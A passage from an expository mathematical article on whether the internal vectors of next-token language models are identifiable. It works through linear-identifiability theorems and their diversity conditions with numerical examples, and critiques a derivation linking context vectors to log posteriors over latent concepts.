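# Identifiability of latent concepts learned through next-token prediction

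## Next-token predictors, latent concepts and identifiability

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Developers train it on large collections of text with a single objective, which is to give more probability to the token that actually came next. No one labels which words are verbs or what language a page is in. To compute its probabilities, though, the network converts the text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and researchers have repeatedly found that these vectors vary in regular ways with properties people have names for, such as gender, tense, sentiment and language. For example, the step from the vector for "easy" to the one for "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest".

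Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) use that example in *All or None* and call the regularity puzzling. Training rewards only the probabilities a model produces, and very different internal vectors can produce exactly the same probabilities. It is therefore unclear why the vectors should line up with recognisable concepts at all, and why this should happen in one model after another. This is a question of identifiability, the statistical term for how far the distribution of observed data determines the unobserved mechanism behind it. Applying the idea to language models requires a formula for how vectors become probabilities and a model of how hidden variables could generate text.

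### From vectors to probabilities

Write x for the text so far and y for a candidate next token. A next-token predictor contains two functions. The function f turns the text into a context vector f(x), and in a modern model this takes the whole network up to its last layer. The function g is a lookup table that stores one token vector g(y) for each token in the vocabulary. (Papers usually call the context vector an embedding or representation, and the token vector an unembedding.) To score a token, the model multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products. The result is their inner product, f(x)·g(y). The softmax function then takes the exponential of each score, which makes it positive, and divides by the total, which makes the probabilities add up to one:

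p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)), where the sum runs over all tokens y′.

*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) showed that GPT-2, GPT-3 and many models outside language have this form.

To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and the network maps the text "The ruler of a kingdom is a" to the context vector (2, 0.5).

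| Token y | Token vector g(y) | Score f(x)·g(y) | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | (1, 1) | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | 12.18 | 0.725 |
| queen | (1, −1) | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.267 |
| cabbage | (−1, 0) | −2 | 0.14 | 0.008 |

For a given context, the log-odds between two tokens depend only on the difference between their vectors. King minus queen is (0, 2), and its inner product with the context vector is 1. This equals the log-odds of king against queen, log(0.725/0.267). Adding the same vector to all three token vectors would change every score by the same amount and leave the probabilities unchanged.

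The formula covers only the vector that the last layer passes to the lookup table. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that theorems built on the formula therefore hold only for the last layer, and that researchers who cite them to support claims about earlier layers go beyond what anyone has proved.

### Hidden variables behind the text

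The softmax formula contains no concepts, so theorists introduce them as unobserved variables in an assumed process that produced the text. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) uses yes-or-no variables and illustrates them with the sentence about the kingdom. The words settle some of the variables (the next word refers to royalty) and leave others open (whether the person is male or female). The probability of an open variable depends on the settled ones. On this account, the odds of king over queen in the table are the odds of male over female, given a royal subject.

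A more general version comes from Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*. Let c stand for a complete setting of all the latent concepts. The process draws c with probability p(c), and c then generates both the context x and the next token y:

p(x, y) = Σ p(x | c) p(y | c) p(c), summed over all settings c.

Once the concepts c are fixed, the context x carries no further information about the next token y. The best possible forecast is therefore p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c) p(c | x), where p(c | x) is the posterior probability of c given the context.

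In this example with invented numbers, language is the only latent concept. One text in ten is French and the rest are English. A text opens with "Pain", which means bread in French and is nine times as likely to open a French text as an English one. Since 0.1 × 9 equals 0.9 × 1, the posterior is one half for each language. If "et" follows "Pain" with probability 0.04 in French and practically never in English, the best forecast gives "et" a probability of 0.02. If "et" does come next, the posterior for French rises to nearly one.

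A forecaster who knew the process that generates the text would compute a posterior over the latent concepts to get the next-token probabilities, so a network that forecasts well may have come to compute something like it. Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argue that a model has to infer a concept running through a whole document to produce coherent next tokens. They prove results for artificial text in which a hidden state changes from word to word and governs which words are likely. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) studies text from an artificial tree-shaped grammar, in which hidden symbols at each level expand into the symbols below. An exact algorithm computes the best forecast by passing messages up and down the tree, and the downward messages are posteriors over the hidden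 symbols. The paper models a network whose layers each carry out one step of that algorithm, and finds that its vectors resemble those of language models trained on the same grammar.

Both results concern text whose hidden structure the researchers designed. Even for such text, predicting the next token doesn't require the full posterior over the concepts. If two settings of the concepts give every next token the same probability, shifting posterior probability from one to the other doesn't change the prediction, so the training objective doesn't directly reward a network for distinguishing them.

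The models also differ in how much they assume. Jiang and colleagues suppose that each combination of concepts has its own token, so that the token reveals every concept. They assume this for simplicity, and no real vocabulary comes close to it. Liu and colleagues allow concepts with any finite number of values, arbitrary dependence among them, and different combinations that produce the same text. In both models, the latent concepts belong to the source of the text and exist whether or not anyone trains a network. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) instead treats the space of latent concepts as something a language model acquires in training, which a prompt then evokes. A finding about such concepts describes the language model, and a further step is needed to infer anything about the world that produced the text.

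### What identifiability means

Suppose someone weighs two boxes together and reads ten kilograms. More careful weighing will sharpen the total and will never reveal how the weight divides between the boxes. The two weights are not identifiable from the total. In general, a statistical model with parameters θ is identifiable if different parameters always give different distributions, or equivalently if

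p_θ = p_θ′ implies θ = θ′.

The definition concerns what unlimited data could settle. Whether a given training run gets there is a separate matter.

Neural networks fail this test. As Roeder and colleagues note, swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the parameters but leaves every output the same. The vectors of a next-token predictor fail it too, because doubling every context vector and halving every token vector leaves every score unchanged. In the toy example, the context vector becomes (4, 1) and the vector for king becomes (0.5, 0.5), but the score is still 2.5. Since both versions give the same scores, no text could show which one a model has.

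Doubling keeps all the directions, but other changes mix the coordinates. If we replace the context vector by (2, 2.5), and the vectors for king, queen and cabbage by (0, 1), (2, −1) and (−1, 0), the scores are still 2.5, 1.5 and −2. In the original table, king and queen differed only in the second coordinate, so we could label that coordinate "gender". In the new version they differ in both, so the label depended on one choice of vectors among infinitely many that predict equally well. In general, we can multiply every context vector by an invertible matrix A and every token vector by the inverse of A's transpose, and the two changes cancel in the inner product.

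Statisticians respond by weakening the requirement. They group parameter settings into equivalence classes, where two settings are in the same class if a transformation of some stated kind turns one into the other. A model is identifiable up to that kind of transformation if any two settings with the same distribution are in the same class. If every change that preserves the distribution were allowed, every model would be identifiable in this sense. A theorem is therefore informative when it describes the class without referring to the distribution and the class is small. Roeder and colleagues proved that the context vectors of next-token predictors are identifiable up to an invertible linear transformation, provided the token vectors vary enough, an assumption known as the diversity condition.

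### Two questions under one name

That theorem compares one model with another, but does not establish whether either model's vectors are related to the variables that generated the text. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) distinguish these two questions in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*. A representation is statistically identifiable if every training run that reaches the best possible score yields the same vectors, up to a simple transformation. It is structurally identifiable if those vectors also match some unobserved component of the process that generated the data, up to a transformation.

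A model's parameters can be statistically identifiable even when the model is wrong. Let y equal x², with x spread evenly between 0 and 1. The line with the smallest average squared error is y = x − 1/6. Everyone who fits a line to enough of these data will find that one, so its slope and intercept are identifiable, even though the true relation is a parabola. Similarly, agreement among fitted models is no evidence that any of them has recovered the truth, because they may all be making the same best approximation.

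The reverse inference does hold, at least for exact recovery up to an invertible transformation, because if every optimal model matches the true variables, any two optimal models match each other. But asking whether vectors recover the generating variables requires assuming that such variables exist and saying something about how they produce text. Comparing models with each other requires neither. Nelson and colleagues observe that the comparison does not even require the softmax formula to be able to represent the true distribution of text, as long as there is a unique best approximation.

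They trace how "identifiability" came to refer both to agreement between solutions and to recovery of the truth. Koopmans and Reiersøl, writing on econometrics in 1950, asked whether only one structure within a model could have generated a given distribution, which assumed that the true structure was in the model. Textbook statistics defines identifiability without that assumption. The two usages merged in independent component analysis, a method for separating mixed signals, such as voices recorded by several microphones. The method treats each recording as a weighted sum of sources that vary independently. In 1994 Pierre Comon showed that any two ways of unmixing the same recordings into independent sources agree except for the order and scale of the sources, as long as at most one source is Gaussian. (Two independent Gaussian sources of equal variance look the same after any rotation,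 so the original pair cannot be determined from the data.) This result establishes agreement between solutions. But if the recordings really are weighted sums of independent sources, one of the solutions is the truth, so agreeing with it means recovering the truth, and researchers in the field seldom had reason to distinguish the two.

When the mixing can be nonlinear, independence alone is not enough to identify the sources. Later work restored identifiability by adding side information, such as a label attached to each observation, and the diversity condition comes from that literature. Roeder and colleagues extended the method to networks that predict rather than generate. Causal representation learning also studies how to recover hidden variables, but it drops the independence requirement, so one variable may influence another. *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*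 (2025) describes the field's usual aim as recovering the causal variables up to their order and a separate rescaling or other transformation of each. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (2024) has a narrower goal, which is to recover the values of a chosen set of concepts without inverting the whole process that produced the data.

### Three uses of "concept"

Papers in this area use "concept" for different things, often within a page of each other. In the latent variable models it means a random variable. *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a discrete latent variable whose values each correspond to a distinct attribute that humans can interpret, such as tense or topic. The definition stipulates that the values are interpretable. The paper's theorem does not establish this, because its conditions concern only probabilities and vectors, and the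 proof would still hold if the values meant nothing to anyone.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) instead starts from the geometric idea that high-level concepts are directions in a vector space, so that moving along one direction takes "king" to "queen". The direction a researcher finds depends on the examples used to define the concept. Lee and colleagues compare a study of gender that used noun pairs like these with another that examined gender bias in sentences about a nurse. Both concepts are called gender, but they don't necessarily correspond to the same direction.

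In ordinary speech and much philosophy, a concept is something a thinker possesses. A person who has the concept of French can wonder whether a page is in French, be wrong about it, and use the answer in other thoughts, such as who could translate the page. A random variable in a statistical model has none of these abilities, nor does a direction in a model's representation space.

Theorems can connect the variable to the direction, since both are mathematical objects. Concluding that the model possesses the concept is a different kind of step, and the field's vocabulary makes it easy to take without noticing. *I Predict Therefore I Am* sets out to explain how language models can "grasp" human-interpretable concepts, but it proves a relation between context vectors and the logarithms of posteriors. The width of a tree's rings varies with past rainfall, in some species closely enough for a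 researcher to estimate the rainfall with a linear formula, yet no one concludes that the tree has a concept of rain. A language model does far more with its vectors than a tree does with its rings, and that may matter, but anyone who thinks it does has to explain which of those further uses amounts to possessing a concept, and why.

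## When identical predictions imply linearly related representations

Two next-token predictors can give every token the same probability after every text even if their context vectors differ by an invertible matrix, as long as the token vectors change to compensate. Roeder and colleagues proved that the context vectors can differ in no other way, provided that both models meet the diversity condition and have the same width d, which is the number of coordinates in each vector.

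### The proof

Let f and g be the context and token functions of one model, and f′ and g′ those of another model with the same width and vocabulary. The theorem has the form

p = p′ implies f(x) = M f′(x) for every text x,

where M is a single invertible d × d matrix.

The proof starts from log-odds. Choose any token y0 as a reference. Models that agree on all probabilities also agree on the log-odds of every token y against y0. The two tokens share a denominator in the softmax formula, so it cancels and leaves

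f(x)·(g(y) − g(y0)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y0)).

Each token y gives one linear equation for the context vector, so d suitable tokens are enough to solve for it. Suppose the width is 2, and in the primed model the tokens y1 and y2 differ from y0 by (3, 1) and (0, 1). After some text, the log-odds of y1 and y2 against y0 are 5 and 2. The context vector (u, v) must satisfy 3u + v = 5 and v = 2, so it is (1, 2). The unprimed model has the same log-odds, but its token differences are (1.5, −0.5) and (0, 1). Its context vector must satisfy 1.5u − 0.5v = 5 and v = 2, so it is (4, 2).

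To treat every text at once, make the d token differences the columns of a matrix, called L in the unprimed model and L′ in the primed one. With ᵀ for the transpose, the equations become Lᵀ f(x) = L′ᵀ f′(x). If the differences are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, L has an inverse, and

f(x) = M f′(x), with M = (Lᵀ)⁻¹ L′ᵀ.

M depends on the token vectors and not on x, so the same matrix works for every text. In the example, M has rows (2, 1) and (0, 1), and it maps (1, 2) to (4, 2).

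M must also be invertible. Roeder and colleagues ensure this by assuming that L′ is invertible too. Marconato and colleagues require only that the unprimed model's context vectors span the whole space, meaning that weighted sums of them reach every point. Every f(x) is an output of M, so M's outputs also fill the space, and M is invertible because it is square. Substituting M f′(x) for f(x) in the log-odds equation then shows that multiplying the primed model's token differences by (Mᵀ)⁻¹ yields the unprimed model's.

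The table adds a second text to the example.

| | Primed model | Unprimed model |
|---|---|---|
| Context vector, text A | (1, 2) | (4, 2) |
| Context vector, text B | (−2, 1) | (−3, 1) |
| Token difference, y1 minus y0 | (3, 1) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| Log-odds of y1 against y0, text A | 3 + 2 = 5 | 6 − 1 = 5 |
| Log-odds of y1 against y0, text B | −6 + 1 = −5 | −4.5 − 0.5 = −5 |
| Lengths of the context vectors, A and B | 2.24 and 2.24 | 4.47 and 3.16 |
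| Angle between the context vectors | 90° | 135° |

Both models make the same predictions, but the two context vectors are perpendicular and equally long in one model and neither in the other. So a researcher who finds that two texts have perpendicular vectors in one model can't infer that they are perpendicular in another model that makes the same predictions.

The relation between the models is linear because softmax makes log-odds a linear function of the context vector. Log-odds depend on the vectors at earlier layers in a much more complicated way, through the computation in all the later layers. Solving linear equations doesn't recover those earlier vectors, so the theorem applies only to the final layer.

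### A forerunner for continuous data

Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues had published a closely related theorem a few months earlier in *ICE-BeeM* (2020). Their models give a probability density to continuous data such as images, conditional on side information such as a label. The density is proportional to the exponential of an inner product between a vector for the image and a vector for the label. The proof compares the density of one image under several labels. Each label has its own normalising constant, so the constants don't cancel. They don't depend on the image, though, so they add only a constant shift. If two models have the same densities, their image vectors f(x) and f′(x) therefore satisfy f(x) = A f′(x) + c, where A is a matrix and c is a constant vector.

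These models predict images, whereas a language model predicts tokens, so the result of Khemakhem and colleagues corresponds to a statement about token vectors. It has the right form for them, since the predictions determine token vectors up to an invertible linear map plus a shift. In an appendix, Roeder and colleagues claim that a linear map alone is enough, which is slightly too strong. For example, adding (1, 0) to each of the token vectors (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 0) leaves the probabilities unchanged but turns the third vector into (0, 0), and no invertible linear map sends a nonzero vector to zero. The theorem about context vectors is unaffected because its proof uses only differences between token vectors.

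Khemakhem and colleagues also assume that their image function is differentiable and that its matrix of derivatives has the highest possible rank. Text is discrete, so a language model has no such derivatives, and the requirement that the vectors span the space replaces this assumption. Khemakhem and colleagues describe a network architecture that provably meets their conditions. Roeder and colleagues did not attempt this for language models, so whether a trained model satisfies the diversity condition has to be tested empirically.

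### When token vectors vary too little

The diversity condition requires the context vectors to span the whole d-dimensional space, and the differences g(y) − g(y0) to span it too. The second requirement takes at least d + 1 tokens, including the reference token y0. The smallest version of GPT-2 uses 768-dimensional representations, so it needs at least 769 tokens, and its vocabulary has about 50,000. Even with enough tokens, the differences may not span the space.

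Marconato and colleagues give an example where the theorem fails, using a model of width 2 with three tokens. The token vectors are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1), so a context vector (a, b) gives the scores a, a + b and a − b. The first coordinate adds the same amount to every score, so it does not affect the probabilities. Adding a cosine wave to it therefore gives a second model with the same predictions. This can turn a straight line of contexts in the first model into a wavy line in the second, which no linear map can do. Replacing the first coordinate with the number of commas in the text would also leave the predictions unchanged.

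Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition mild, arguing that a model's parameters are random when training starts. Three random points in a plane have zero probability of lying exactly on a line. For the same reason, if we take d + 1 random token vectors and subtract one of them from each of the others, the differences have zero probability of being linearly dependent. But this argument only covers the start of training. Training changes the vectors in ways that are far from random, and the paper reports no check of the condition in trained models.

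Roeder and colleagues note that most of the variation in a network's vectors tends to lie in relatively few directions, with mostly noise in the rest. Token differences could therefore be strictly independent but still nearly dependent. This does not matter if two models agree exactly, but real models never do, and a nearly dependent set of equations can turn a small disagreement in log-odds into a large one in the context vectors.

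### Models of different width

Roeder and colleagues tested their prediction on four published versions of GPT-2. They ran about 2,000 sentences through each, reduced each set of vectors to its directions of greatest variation, and measured how well linear maps could align the vectors of every pair of models. The vectors from the last layer were much more strongly correlated than those from three earlier layers. This fits the theory, but the theorem doesn't strictly apply to these models, because they have different widths and an invertible square matrix can't relate vectors of 768 coordinates to longer ones.

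Marconato and colleagues removed the equal-width requirement and the diversity condition. They separate the part of each vector that affects the predictions from the part that doesn't. Let C be the span of the context vectors and T the span of the token differences. Any component of a context vector perpendicular to T contributes nothing to the log-odds, and neither does any component of a token difference perpendicular to C. Suppose, for example, that every context vector has the form (a, b, 0) and every token difference has the form (c, 0, e). Each set of vectors spans a plane, but their inner product is ac, so only the first coordinate affects the predictions.

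The effective subspace for contexts is the orthogonal projection of T onto C, and for tokens it is the orthogonal projection of C onto T. In the example, both projections are the line along the first coordinate, but in general they can differ. If all the context vectors lie along (1, 0) and all the token differences along (1, 1), the effective subspace is the first line for contexts and the second for tokens. The definition uses projections rather than the intersection of C and T because these two lines meet only at zero, yet the inner products are not zero. The two effective subspaces always have the same dimension, which Marconato and colleagues call the model's effective complexity.

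Their Theorem 5 states that two models of any widths give the same next-token distribution if and only if they are equivalent in the following sense. They have the same effective complexity, and

P f(x) = M P′ f′(x) and Q (g(y) − g(y0)) = N Q′ (g′(y) − g′(y0)).

Here P and Q project vectors onto the effective subspaces for contexts and tokens, and P′ and Q′ do the same in the other model. The matrices M and N are invertible as maps between those subspaces, and together they preserve the inner products. The paper calls this relation extended linear equivalence. When the widths are equal and the diversity condition holds, the projections leave every vector unchanged and the theorem reduces to the earlier one.

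Adding a third coordinate to the unprimed model in the table shows how the result applies to models of different widths. Text A's context vector becomes (4, 2, h), where h is any number, and the token difference becomes (1.5, −0.5, 0), so the log-odds are still 5. Projecting the context vector onto the effective subspace removes h and gives (4, 2, 0). The matrix with rows (2, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0) maps the primed model's (1, 2) to this projected vector.

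The proof is the same as before up to the matrix L, which may now have no inverse. Marconato and colleagues instead use a pseudo-inverse, which reverses a matrix on the part of the space where it loses no information and returns zero elsewhere. This gives a linear map from each model's effective subspace to the other's. A linear map can't increase the number of dimensions, so the two effective complexities must be equal.

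The theorem holds in both directions, so two models have the same next-token distribution exactly when their representations are extended-linearly equivalent. The representations can differ only by a linear change within the effective subspace, but in any way outside it. Effective complexity depends only on the distribution, so it can be computed without the representation vectors. It is the rank, or largest number of linearly independent rows, of a table with a row for each text, a column for each token and the log-odds against y0 as entries.

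This limits the argument from random initial weights. With a vocabulary of two tokens, the table has only one nonzero column, so its rank is at most one, and no model of width 2 can satisfy the diversity condition, whatever its initial weights. More generally, a model must fail the condition if it matches a distribution whose effective complexity is below the model's width. Human text is so varied that its table probably has a rank well above the width of any model. If so, this objection doesn't apply to human text, but no model can match the text's distribution exactly.

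The theorem permits distortions of any size outside the effective subspace, but Marconato and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that trained models mostly don't have large ones. When researchers plot a model's vectors along the directions of greatest variation, they often see regular patterns, such as parallel lines between related words. Large distortions would dominate such a plot and hide the patterns, so seeing them suggests that the distortions are small, at least in the models people have plotted. The theorem can't explain why they would be small. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the chosen width may happen to satisfy the diversity condition, or that the architecture and the training algorithm make some of the equivalent models more likely than others.

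### What next-token prediction leaves free in the state

The same equations imply that, within a single model, two texts with exactly the same next-token distribution must have the same context vector if the diversity condition holds, because the log-odds then determine that vector completely. Suppose one prompt is an instruction to write "OK" followed by a story in French, and another is the same instruction but for a story in English. If a model gave exactly the same next-token probabilities after both prompts, its final-layer vector couldn't encode which language comes next. In practice the probabilities would differ slightly, and so would the vectors. The model can still write the right story, because its earlier layers have access to the whole prompt again when it predicts the token after "OK".

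Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, makes this distinction precise by defining a summary of the past as predictive sufficient if the next-token distribution is a function of it. Such a summary can omit facts that matter only for later tokens, but it can't omit anything that matters for the next one. If a summary merges two histories with different next-token distributions, any predictor that relies on it must do worse than the best possible forecast.

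Predictive sufficiency alone doesn't make representations linear. If a list of numbers is predictive sufficient, so is the list of their cubes, since a suitable function can undo the cubing before computing the probabilities. A language model's output layer can't do this, because it only takes inner products. Hong shows that any invertible linear change of the state leaves the predictions unchanged if the output layer is adjusted to match, because the matrix and its inverse cancel. One such change is whitening, which rescales and mixes the coordinates until they are uncorrelated and vary equally. Hong's proof shows that this freedom exists, but the theorems of Roeder and Marconato and their colleagues are needed to establish its limits.

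Another of Hong's results concerns changes outside the effective subspace over time. Suppose one part of the state is predictively sufficient, while the other takes an independent random step after each token, with mean squared size ρ, and gets no weight in the output layer. Token predictions can still be optimal. But if the model updates its state H times without reading new tokens, its best prediction for the second part is that it stays the same, while the true value keeps moving. Independent steps add up in mean square, so the expected squared error is Hρ. This result requires the first part to evolve without noise, a condition that appears in the appendix but not in the theorem. Otherwise, Hρ is a lower bound on the error.

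For example, in a text that records tosses of a fair coin, the next toss is always heads with probability one half, so good predictions require no memory of earlier tosses. A network's state might still include a running count of heads minus tails. After eight unseen tosses, the best guess for that count has an expected squared error of eight, even though the predicted probability for each toss is still exactly right.

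This drift has no effect on the output of an ordinary language model, which reads each new token before it predicts the next. It may matter for newer systems that feed a hidden vector back into the network as a "continuous thought" in place of a word, because the whole vector becomes input to the next step. Hong trains no models, so the size of the effect in such systems remains an open question. The result does show that even excellent token predictions don't guarantee that the rest of the state is free of drift.

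### A theorem without concepts

Neither theorem assumes hidden variables behind the text, as Marconato and colleagues state explicitly. They build on Theorem 5 to ask which linear patterns all models with the same distribution share, and note that such patterns could in principle hold among random strings of letters and digits.

The comparison also requires a common vocabulary. Two models that split words differently assign probabilities to different sets of tokens, so their distributions can't be equal in the sense of the theorem. Marconato and colleagues conjecture that a version of the result holds for the tokens that both vocabularies share.

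So if two models satisfy the premises and a linear formula can identify the language of a text from one model's final-layer vectors, another linear formula can identify it from the other's. The first formula's success therefore can't be just an accident of one training run. This doesn't show that language was among the variables that generated the text, or that either model has a separate coordinate for it.

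## When representations recover the concepts that generated the text

If two models make the same predictions, their context vectors are linearly related, whatever produced the text. *I Predict Therefore I Am* attempts the further step from the vectors to the source. From their model of text, in which the context x and the next token y are independent given the discrete concepts c, Liu and colleagues derive

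f(x) ≈ A [log p(c | x)] + b.

The bracket contains one entry for every joint setting of the concepts, A is a fixed matrix, and b is a fixed vector. If the formula is right, a network trained only to predict tokens encodes the log posterior probabilities that an ideal reader would assign to these settings, mixed by a linear map.

### The derivation

Bayes' rule gives the posterior over the concepts once the next token has arrived as well. Since x adds nothing about y when c is known,

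p(c | x, y) = p(y | c) p(c | x) / p(y | x).

Rearranging and taking logarithms gives

log p(y | x) = log p(c | x) + log p(y | c) − log p(c | x, y).

The left side does not contain c, so averaging the right side over c leaves the equation true. Liu and colleagues average with the weights p(c | y), the probability of each setting given the token alone:

log p(y | x) = Σ p(c | y) log p(c | x) + b(y) − h(x, y).

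Here b(y) = Σ p(c | y) log p(y | c) depends only on the token. The last term, h(x, y) = Σ p(c | y) log p(c | x, y), depends on both the token and the text.

On the model's side, log p(y | x) is the score f(x)·g(y) minus the softmax normaliser, which cancels when we subtract the equation for a reference token y0:

(g(y) − g(y0))·f(x) = Σ [p(c | y) − p(c | y0)] log p(c | x) + b(y) − b(y0) − [h(x, y) − h(x, y0)].

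As in the proof by Roeder and colleagues, the diversity condition supplies d tokens besides y0 whose vector differences form an invertible matrix L. Call these d + 1 tokens the anchors. Let D be the matrix with a row for each anchor other than y0, a column for each setting of the concepts, and the entries p(c | y) − p(c | y0). Then

f(x) = A [log p(c | x)] + b − r(x), with A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹ D.

The remainder r(x) is (Lᵀ)⁻¹ times the list of differences h(x, y) − h(x, y0). So far the result is exact, as long as the model matches the source's distribution and the probabilities inside the logarithms are positive. But r(x) may depend on the text in any way, so the theorem is informative only if r(x) is small.

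Three quantities control it in the paper. The first, ε, is the probability that c is not the most likely setting given both x and y, so a small ε means that the text and its next token together almost settle the concepts. The second is the total variation distance between p(c | y) and p(c | y0), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between them. The third, δ, bounds how far log p(c | x, y) and log p(c | x, y0) can differ for any setting c, and the paper calls this bound the coverage condition. Writing TV for the total variation distance, Liu and colleagues show that |h(x, y) − h(x, y0)| is at most about

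2 TV |log ε| + δ.

The first part comes from the change in weights between the two tokens, multiplied by logarithms that can be as large as |log ε|. The second comes from the change in the logarithms. The bound goes to zero if ε and δ go to zero and TV shrinks faster than 1/|log ε|. TV is fixed for each source, so this limit describes a sequence of different sources rather than one source with longer and longer contexts.

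Liu and colleagues defend the total variation condition by arguing that a typical token involves few concepts and each concept can produce many tokens, so the posterior should not change much from one token to another. They acknowledge that the condition is hard to verify in practice.

### A concept that the next token only partly reveals

Suppose a concept c is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the next token is either y0 or y1. The probability of y1 is 0.9 when c = 1 and 0.1 when c = 0. If the posterior probability that c = 1 given the text is q, the probability of y1 given the text is 0.1 + 0.8q. The table compares this source with one whose tokens reveal the concept completely and one whose tokens reveal almost nothing about it.

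| Posterior of c = 1 | Posterior log-odds | Token log-odds, probabilities 1 and 0 | Token log-odds, 0.9 and 0.1 | Token log-odds, 0.51 and 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 1.52 | 0.0320 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 4.60 | 2.11 | 0.0392 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 6.91 | 2.19 | 0.0399 |

The formula is exact when tokens fully reveal the concept. In the source with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the token log-odds level off as the evidence for c = 1 grows. They can't exceed log 9, or about 2.20, because even a reader who is certain that c = 1 expects y0 one time in ten. The output layer uses only these log-odds, so a model of width 1 that matches this source must have context vectors that level off in the same way.

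The linear part of the formula keeps growing as the text becomes more informative. For this source it is 0.8 times the posterior log-odds, so it equals 1.76, 3.68 and 5.53 in the last three rows. The remainder, which is the gap between the linear part and the token log-odds, grows from 0.24 to 1.56 to 3.34 even though ε goes to zero. This conflicts with a clause of the theorem under which the formula is exact whenever ε = 0, with no condition on TV or δ. If the text settles the concept completely, some of the log-posteriors are minus infinity, while the token log-odds stay at 2.20.

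The clause evaluates h incorrectly. Liu and colleagues reason that when x and y determine the concepts, p(c | x, y) is 1 at the true setting and its logarithm is 0. But h averages the logarithm over all settings with the weights p(c | y), which can be positive even for settings that the text has ruled out. Apart from a constant for each token, −h(x, y) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p(c | x, y) from p(c | y), which measures how far the text changes the concept distribution given the token alone. At a posterior of 0.99, this divergence is 0.36 for y1, which agrees with the text, and 1.92 for y0, which conflicts with it. The difference is the remainder of 1.56.

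In an early version of the paper, Liu and colleagues reached the same conclusion by a different argument. They argued that when the text leaves little doubt that the setting is c*, p(c* | y) is also close to 1. But in the example, p(c = 1 | y0) is 0.1 regardless of the text.

Flattening also weakens the training signal. A model that treats a posterior of 0.999 as 0.99 gives y1 a probability of 0.892 instead of the correct 0.8992, which adds about 0.0003 nats of loss per prediction (a nat is the unit of log-loss with natural logarithms). Cai and Shi (2026), in *An Identifiability Theory of Masked Prediction*, prove a related result for models that fill in hidden parts of a sequence. If the data mix two regimes, such as code and prose, and the visible part always shows which regime applies, a model can badly misestimate their overall proportions with almost no increase in loss. That increase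 shrinks exponentially as the visible part grows. Next-token training on whole texts avoids the strict form of this problem because it also scores the first tokens, before the regime is clear. But late in a text, the loss is similarly insensitive to how confident the model is about a concept that the text has already made clear.

### What the coverage condition requires

The 0.9 and 0.1 source violates both the total variation and coverage conditions, so the approximate part of the theorem doesn't apply to it. The following argument about which sources satisfy these conditions is not in the paper, but it uses only the paper's definitions.

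Dividing Bayes' rule for y by Bayes' rule for y0 gives

p(c | x, y) / p(c | x, y0) = [p(y | c) / p(y0 | c)] × [p(y0 | x) / p(y | x)].

The coverage condition keeps the logarithm of the left side between −δ and δ for every setting c of the concepts, so log [p(y | c) / p(y0 | c)] always lies within δ of the log-odds of y against y0 after the text x. If δ is near zero, this ratio is nearly the same for every c, and seeing y instead of y0 reveals almost nothing about the concepts. The same bound holds after any other text x′, so the log-odds of the two anchors can differ by at most 2δ between any two texts.

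But the anchors' log-odds determine the context vector. If L stays fixed while δ goes to zero, all context vectors converge to one point, and the formula holds only because nothing varies. If L shrinks so that the vectors stay apart, its inverse grows and magnifies the error in h by the same factor as the signal.

The last column of the table shows the second case. Here the model has width 1 and the two token vectors differ by 0.02, so A is 1. Dividing the log-odds by 0.02 gives context vectors of 1.60, 1.96 and 2.00, whereas the formula predicts 2.20, 4.60 and 6.91. The absolute error in the log-odds is small, as the theorem guarantees, but the error in the context vector is larger than the vector itself in the bottom two rows. The formula f(x) = 4q − 2 fits these context vectors almost perfectly. When tokens are weakly informative, the context vector is linear in the posterior rather than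 in its logarithm.

Liu and colleagues describe the coverage condition as a bound on the settings "relevant for generating" the text and the tokens, which might exclude some settings. But the proof averages over every setting with positive probability given y0, so the bound must hold for all of them. To avoid this problem, the theorem would have to bound the remainder relative to the linear term. Fully revealing anchors satisfy this trivially, and they resemble Jiang and colleagues' assumption that a token reveals every concept.

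### One column for every joint setting

Even if the remainder were zero, the size of A would be a problem, because A has one column for each joint setting of the concepts. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 joint settings, while the context vector in the smallest GPT-2 has 768 coordinates. A linear map from a million dimensions to 768 sends infinitely many inputs to the same output, so A has no inverse, and the context vector does not in general determine the posterior. "Up to a linear transformation" is therefore a much weaker claim here than in the comparison of two models, where M was square and invertible.

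In the early version, Liu and colleagues claimed that A was invertible. They assumed that D was square, with as many anchors besides y0 as settings of the concepts, and that it was invertible too. No source can satisfy this assumption, because each row of D is the difference between two probability distributions. The entries of each row therefore add up to zero, so D sends the vector of ones to zero and has no inverse. The latest version drops the assumption and has "linear transformation" in its abstract, although the abstract on the conference's page still has "invertible linear transformation".

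Recovery is possible if the posterior has a simpler form. Suppose that, given the text, the twenty concepts are independent. The logarithm of the joint posterior is then a sum with one term per concept. Any amount common to all settings drops out, because the rows of D add up to zero, and what remains is

f(x) = a₁ λ₁(x) + … + a₂₀ λ₂₀(x) + b,

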